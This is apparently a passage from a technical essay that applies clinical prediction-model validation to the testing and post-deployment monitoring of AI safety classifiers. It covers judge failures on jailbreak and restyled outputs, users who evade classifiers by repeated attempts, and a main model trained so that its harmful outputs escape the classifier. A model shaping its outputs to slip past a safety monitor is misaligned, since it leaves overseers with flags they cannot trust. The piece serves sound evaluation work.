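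Later work suggested that the model's scores partly reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 patients. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports another independent test, covering 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, sensitivity was 14.7%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

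A safety classifier could make the same mistake. AI models often attach warnings to risky answers, and a classifier may learn to flag the warnings. It would then do well on a test set full of answers with warnings but add little in deployment, where some dangerous answers have no warning because the main model failed to detect the risk. An evaluator can check for this problem by calculating sensitivity separately for harmful outputs without warnings.

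Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same systems. The table gives results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

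| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds would not transfer. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have raised many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. Even 60% overstates Michigan's sensitivity, because Wong and colleagues excluded the 30% of its sepsis cases for which the model had no usable score before sepsis began. Counting those cases as misses would lower the figure to about 42%.

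Data from more patients in these four systems would do little to help predict the AUROC in a fifth. Each system's AUROC already has a confidence interval no more than about 0.02 wide. But if the four systems were a random sample, a rough calculation on the log-odds scale gives a 95% range of 0.62 to 0.97 for the AUROC in the next system. The small number of systems limits what an evaluator can conclude, and a safety classifier tested on a million outputs from only two AI models has the same weakness.

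The result also depends on whether each hospital stay or each prediction counts as a case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays. They first gave each stay one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for the others. The AUROC was 0.86. When they instead checked predictions throughout each stay to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Other studies found smaller drops. Dutta and colleagues, for example, got 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction under the research definition, so some of the fall probably reflects how Tuttle and colleagues did the calculation.

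If a classifier has a false alarm rate of 2% per output and its errors are independent, a harmless chat conversation with 50 outputs has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator who suspends users after a single flag therefore needs to know the false alarm rate per conversation. The rate per output is enough if the operator blocks single outputs instead.

### The same outputs in a different style

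In hospital comparisons, patients, staff and record-keeping all differ, which makes it hard to say what caused a drop in performance. With text, an evaluator can change one feature and keep the rest the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) started with 100 model outputs, 50 of which a majority of three people had labelled harmful. They had a language model rewrite each output as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten outputs without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels in 99% to 100% of cases. The table shows the share of harmful outputs that each of four safety judges missed.

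| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The story style tripled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate, from 6 of the 50 harmful outputs to 18, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. WildGuard's rise from 1 miss to 6 is less certain, because a different 50 outputs might have given a much smaller difference.

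Part of the change was a shift in scores, which a different threshold might fix. The three judges that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms. The HarmBench classifier's false alarm rate, for example, fell from 22% to 14%, but its accuracy at its usual threshold also fell, from 83% to 75%. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, raised more false alarms on stories. An operator who set one threshold using ordinary answers would get a different balance of errors when users asked for fiction.

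In a second experiment, Eiras and colleagues altered the outputs to mislead the judges but left the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original outputs, missed all 50 harmful outputs under some of these alterations. The ranking on ordinary test data therefore did not predict which judge would withstand deliberate deception.

### Judges on outputs from jailbreak attacks

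*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and sent them to four open-weight models, both directly and with several kinds of jailbreak attack. They collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. To compare attacks and models fairly, they also drew a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

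Many of the judges' results were close to that. The HarmBench classifier was only 45% accurate on outputs that Llama 3.1 8B gave to direct requests, and 58% accurate on the corresponding outputs from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem either, because the judges tended to fail on the same outputs.

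By clinical standards, the main weakness is partial verification. The researchers labelled only outputs that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They did this to save money, since most attacks fail and produce obvious refusals. As a result, the harmless outputs in their sample are all ones that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged, and the sample contains none of the harmful outputs it missed.

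A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of outputs can affect AUROC. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 outputs. StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them, of which 220 are harmful and 780 are harmless, and the other 9,000 are plain refusals. A second judge ranks harmful outputs above harmless flagged ones in 55% of pairs, and above refusals in 99% of pairs. Its AUROC is 0.55 on the flagged outputs and (780 × 0.55 + 9,000 × 0.99) / 9,780 = 0.95 on all of them. The HarmBench classifier that scored 45% and 58% in the paper was 83% accurate on the original outputs of Eiras and colleagues. The near-chance figures describe a difficult subset, so they don't support the paper's broader claim that judges in adversarial evaluations perform only slightly better than a coin flip.

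That subset still matters for measuring attacks, because testers count a flagged output as a successful attack. Of the 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, people judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful, so a tester who relied on StrongREJECT alone would have been wrong about most of these apparent successes. (The paper swaps the two percentages, giving 78% for the harmful outputs.)

The paper corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it with the judge's positive predictive value. In one comparison, an attack based on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because it assumes each success rests on a single flagged output. With a positive predictive value of 22% and independent errors, five flagged outputs for the same request would include at least one harmful output 71% of the time. The researchers therefore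 advise testers to collect several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

A clinical reviewer would raise some further points:

- The 6,642 outputs come from only 100 requests, or about 66 each. If the results for each request had a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 470 independent outputs.
- The labels depend on whether the AI model complied, even if its instructions would not work. Judges that learned another definition of harm lose accuracy for that reason alone.
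- The researchers checked 90 of the paid labellers' assignments and agreed on 95%. Errors at that rate could not reduce a good judge to chance, but the paper gives no kappa.
- They propose a more reliable benchmark made of the 41 requests that the judges found easiest, on which average accuracy was 70%. They chose the requests and measured the accuracy on the same data, so the figure includes optimism.

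All four judges date from 2024, so the results do not establish a newer judge's error rate. They are still a reason to test a newer judge on outputs from the attacks it will face.

### When users adapt to the classifier

In all the clinical examples, including the difference between Emory's patients and Michigan's, the shift has nothing to do with the model's weaknesses. Some patients hide how much they drink or exaggerate their pain, but they don't search for inputs that a particular model gets wrong, as some users of AI systems do. When a classifier blocks these users, they try something else, and the harmful outputs that remain are increasingly the kind it misses. Van Amsterdam's reassuring result for diagnosis, that discrimination holds when only prevalence changes, assumes that harmful cases look the same in both settings, but deploying the classifier changes what they look like.

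Even an unskilled user can get harmful outputs past a classifier by trying repeatedly. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful outputs at random, a user who obtains ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. If the misses follow a pattern, a user who discovers the pattern can use it repeatedly, and the classifier's sensitivity to that user's harmful outputs may be close to zero. The 90% sensitivity in the running example is an average over outputs that nobody selected for their ability to evade the classifier.

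Repeated sampling can also make a model look less safe than it is. Suppose a tester samples 100 responses to each request and counts the request as a successful attack if the judge flags any of them. With a false alarm rate of 2% and independent errors, a model that never produced anything harmful would appear to fail on 87% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and some attacks use a judge's score to guide their search. Both practices disproportionately select outputs that the judge gets wrong. A second judge with different weaknesses, or a person, should check the selected outputs.

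Spam filtering and fraud detection are closer comparisons than medicine in this respect, because spammers reword messages that a filter blocks and fraudsters change their pattern of payments. It makes sense to train such systems on older cases and test them on newer ones, because a random split would put messages from the same campaign in both the training and test sets. If jailbreaks are dated, an evaluator can likewise test a safety classifier only on those that appeared after its training data ended.

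The comparison with spam and fraud detection also has limits, because operators of safety classifiers get few reports of what their classifiers miss. Recipients report spam that reaches their inbox, and cardholders dispute payments they did not make, so operators of spam filters and fraud detectors eventually learn about many of their misses. Learning this way does little damage when the miss is one unwanted message, but operators of safety classifiers cannot take back dangerous instructions once a user has them.

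An evaluator can look for such misses before release by paying skilled people to try to get past the classifier, letting them see its verdicts and adapt. The evaluator should report the number of testers, how much time and how many attempts they had, and how often they succeeded. If all of 300 attempts fail, the evaluator cannot use the rule of three to put the miss rate below 1%, because the rule assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. A more skilled or more patient attacker may succeed soon after release.

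## Checking the classifier after deployment

A classifier that did well before release can get worse as users, topics and AI models change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes every clinical model as having an expiration date, usually unstated. In medicine, checking a model by comparing its new predictions with later outcomes can give the wrong answer, because doctors act on the predictions and so change the outcomes.

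### How a model in use changes its own test data

Suppose doctors give a drug to every patient a model scores as likely to have a heart attack, and the drug works. Many of those patients never have the heart attack, so in the records they look like false alarms. Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When a model's alerts made treatment 16 percentage points more common, its sensitivity calculated from the records was too low by about 40% and its positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model was as good as before.

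A harmful model can also look better after deployment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example:

1. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people, because the treatment has side effects.
2. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the model predicts this correctly.
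3. The hospital now treats only patients with a good predicted survival, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours.
4. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped most, and more of them die.
5. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, which makes the model's ranking more accurate.

The table puts invented numbers on this case and on the heart attack drug, with 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients in each.

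| | Radiotherapy withdrawn from high-risk patients | Drug given to high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the low-risk group | 30 deaths, before and after | 10 heart attacks, before and after |
| Events in the high-risk group | 50 deaths before, 80 after | 50 heart attacks before, 20 after |
| AUROC before deployment | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| AUROC after deployment | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A hospital that watched only the AUROC would keep the model that cost 30 lives and withdraw the one that prevented 30 heart attacks.

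Calibration fails in both cases, since each model predicted 50 events in the high-risk group. The failure shows that something changed, but not whether the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which is a little too strong. A hospital could use such a model to stop a painful treatment that did nothing for survival, and patients would avoid the side effects while the predictions stayed calibrated.

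The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. In that setting, accuracy on historical data, even in an external validation, does not guarantee that using the model will help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors get the model and others do not, and researchers compare how their patients fare. Hospitals could also hide the scores of randomly chosen patients and test the model on those patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that hiding scores becomes hard to defend once staff rely on them.

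### Why blocked outputs are easier to check, and when they are not

A doctor cannot find out what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Most of this problem disappears for a classifier that reads complete outputs, because blocking an output does not change its text. An evaluator can take the blocked output from the logs, label it and find out whether the flag was right.

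A classifier that acts before the output is complete can prevent evaluators from seeing what the model would have written. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that scores a response while the model is writing it and blocks the rest after a single flag. The evaluator then has only a fragment, which may be harmless even if the full response would not have been. With Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answers the flagged requests, so Fable's own answer may not exist. One remedy is a shadow run, in which the new classifier scores real traffic but blocks nothing, while the old one stays in force. Evaluators can also have the model finish a sample of the stopped outputs offline, several times each, and label the results.

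After a block, some users reword the request and others stop asking. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. If people with harmless biology questions leave, the number of false alarms falls even though the classifier is no better. An operator can separate this effect from a real improvement by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version, much as researchers assign doctors in a cluster trial. Each account has to stay on one version because a block affects what the same user asks next.

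The most serious distortion occurs when a developer trains the main model to get low scores from the classifier. In the running example, the classifier catches 900 harmful outputs in a million and misses 100. Suppose that after such training the model produces only 50 harmful outputs of the kind the classifier catches, but 150 of the kind it misses. The number of harmful outputs that reach users has risen by half, but the 94% fall in correct flags makes the training look successful. The classifier's sensitivity is now 25%, down from 90%. The developer needs a check that wasn't used in the training, such as human labels on a random sample of unflagged outputs.

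### What to watch

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European regulators urge hospitals to monitor their models but do not specify how to detect a decline. For a safety classifier, the easiest signal to track is the flag rate. The classifier in the running example flags 2.09% of a million outputs, and chance would move that figure by only about 0.03 percentage points, so a change in traffic shows up quickly, but a loss of sensitivity may not. If the classifier began to miss half of the harmful outputs it now catches, it would raise 450 fewer flags, but a rise in the false alarm rate from 2.00% to 2.05% would more than offset that drop.

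Operators can also compare the whole distribution of scores with an earlier one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Across four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the monitor detected 87% of the changes without raising an alarm on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average.

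These changes were very large, since the reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. Leong therefore cautions that the test measured how well the monitor detected a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic until Leong reset the monitor on representative data. In the running example, doubling harmful outputs from 0.1% to 0.2% could move the cumulative distribution of scores by at most 0.001. By the usual formula, a gap that small becomes statistically significant only with about 3.7 million scores in each set. Score monitoring is good for noticing a new kind of user or a software fault, but people still have to label outputs to find out whether the classifier is missing more harm.

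Another easy check is to run a fixed set of labelled outputs through the classifier every day. The scores should barely change. If they shift noticeably, someone has altered the classifier, its prompt or the software around it.

### A monthly audit

Suppose the service produces a million outputs a month and the operator can label 10,000 of them, which takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 misses are among the 20,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores. The operator draws a random sample from each of three groups. Before anyone sees the results, the operator also sets the number of harmful outputs that will trigger a response.

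| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful outputs expected | Trigger | Change with an 80% chance of setting off the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,880 | 3,000 | 129 | 107 or fewer | Catches fall from 900 to about 680 |
| Unflagged, highest scores | 20,000 | 4,000 | 12 | 19 or more | Misses in this group rise from 60 to about 113 |
| All other outputs | 959,120 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 1 or more | Misses in this group rise from 40 to about 515 |

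If prevalence stays the same, a fall to 680 catches means sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 68%. The audit would probably not detect a drop to 80%. Pooling four months of labels would reveal a fall to about 790 catches, but the operator would learn of it months late. The audit is weakest in the last row, so the operator should also keep testers looking for ways past the classifier.

The flagged labels also allow a rough check of calibration. With 129 harmful outputs, the ratio of observed to predicted harm could range from about 0.84 to 1.18 by chance. To estimate overall sensitivity, the operator has to weight the three groups by their sampling rates.

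Even if nothing has changed, at least one trigger will go off in about 17% of months, or about two a year. The operator should therefore start with checks that take little effort, relabeling the harmful outputs and drawing a second sample. If the second sample also crosses the limit, the operator can send more outputs to human review while developers look for the cause. For the most serious harms, one confirmed miss should be enough to start an investigation.

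Triggers for false alarms are easier to set, because reviewers notice the extra work. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter with a false alarm rate of 1% sends analysts 500 legitimate messages a day. At 1.5% it sends 750. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages would not reveal this difference.

Privacy rules limit how far back an audit can go. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find false alarms, and then deletes nearly all of it. An auditor using such logs has to draw each sample within 30 days and cannot go back to deleted outputs when the harm policy changes.

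### Updating the classifier

When a clinical model declines, statisticians advise against discarding it and starting again. They try small corrections before large ones:

1. Adjust the intercept, which moves every score up or down. This is often enough when only the prevalence has changed, and it takes few cases because it estimates one number.
2. Adjust the slope as well, if the scores have become too extreme or too close together.
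3. Refit the weights of the features, and perhaps add new features, if the model no longer ranks cases well. This takes far more data and brings back the risk of overfitting.

Clinical prediction researchers choose the smallest correction that clearly improves the fit, then test the corrected model on new cases. The two corrections smaller than refitting leave the ranking of cases unchanged, so only refitting can restore lost detections without adding false alarms.

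Refitting a clinical model on patients it has already affected can undo its benefits. In the heart attack example, 20% of the high-risk patients have a heart attack once they take the drug, so a refitted model would estimate their risk at 20%. If doctors give the drug only to patients with an estimated risk above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and its heart attack rate would return to 50%. This could happen with models that update automatically, such as the covid-19 models in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*. Safety classifiers mostly avoid this problem because blocking an output does not change its label. But the classifier would already catch about nine in ten of the harmful outputs from the monthly audit, so developers who refit on them need to add missed cases from other sources.

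How much an evaluator has to test again depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Threshold or intercept | Sensitivity and false alarm rate, on existing labelled outputs |
| The language model or prompt inside the classifier | The full validation, on existing labelled outputs that nobody used for tuning |
| The AI model whose outputs the classifier reads | The full validation, on newly labelled outputs from that model |
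| The harm policy | The full validation, after relabelling |

A classifier needs full revalidation when the language model inside it is replaced, even if the new model's maker describes it as an improvement, because the same output may get a different score and the old threshold loses its meaning. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, changing the main model also changes the classifier. The classifier's first stage is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the main model's internal activations, so the weights fitted for one model do not carry over to the next. The probe also supplies 55% of the final score for exchanges that reach the second stage.

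### What companies have published

Anthropic has released more figures than most operators, but in units that are hard to compare.

| Date | Classifiers | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | First constitutional classifiers | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations |
| December 2025 | Their successor, in a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% of queries flagged |
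| June 2026 | Fable 5 at launch | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 after retraining | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model |

Flagging 0.1% of queries, for example, could affect about 5% of sessions with 50 queries each.

The 0.38 in the first row comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant, but a real increase of that size would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the later 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries and calls it an 87% drop. In the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, however, 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, including any harmful ones. The paper also compares the new system with a rebuilt version of the old one, which refused 0.073% of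 production traffic. Compared with that version, the drop is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system did.

None of these figures is a miss rate for real traffic. The closest substitute comes from paid attackers, who made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over about 1,700 hours. They found one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight dangerous test questions, which is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find.

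Anthropic's reports on its updates to Fable 5 have the same gap. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic did not say how much more often. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports the 85% fall in fallbacks and says the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a large fall was possible without letting much harm through. Without the miss rates before and after the update, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from better discrimination and how much from a looser boundary.

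Users report false alarms but not misses, so false alarms are easier to count. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic invites people to appeal mistaken flags. Some operators also withhold what they know. *SIRF* (2026), which describes a content-risk model in commercial use, omits traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals, citing compliance.

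Outside testers cannot easily check a deployed classifier. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards sent some test prompts to a weaker model, with a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark. It adds that any score measured with the classifiers on can change, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. Testers should therefore date every result and rerun a small fixed set of prompts before comparing results from different dates.
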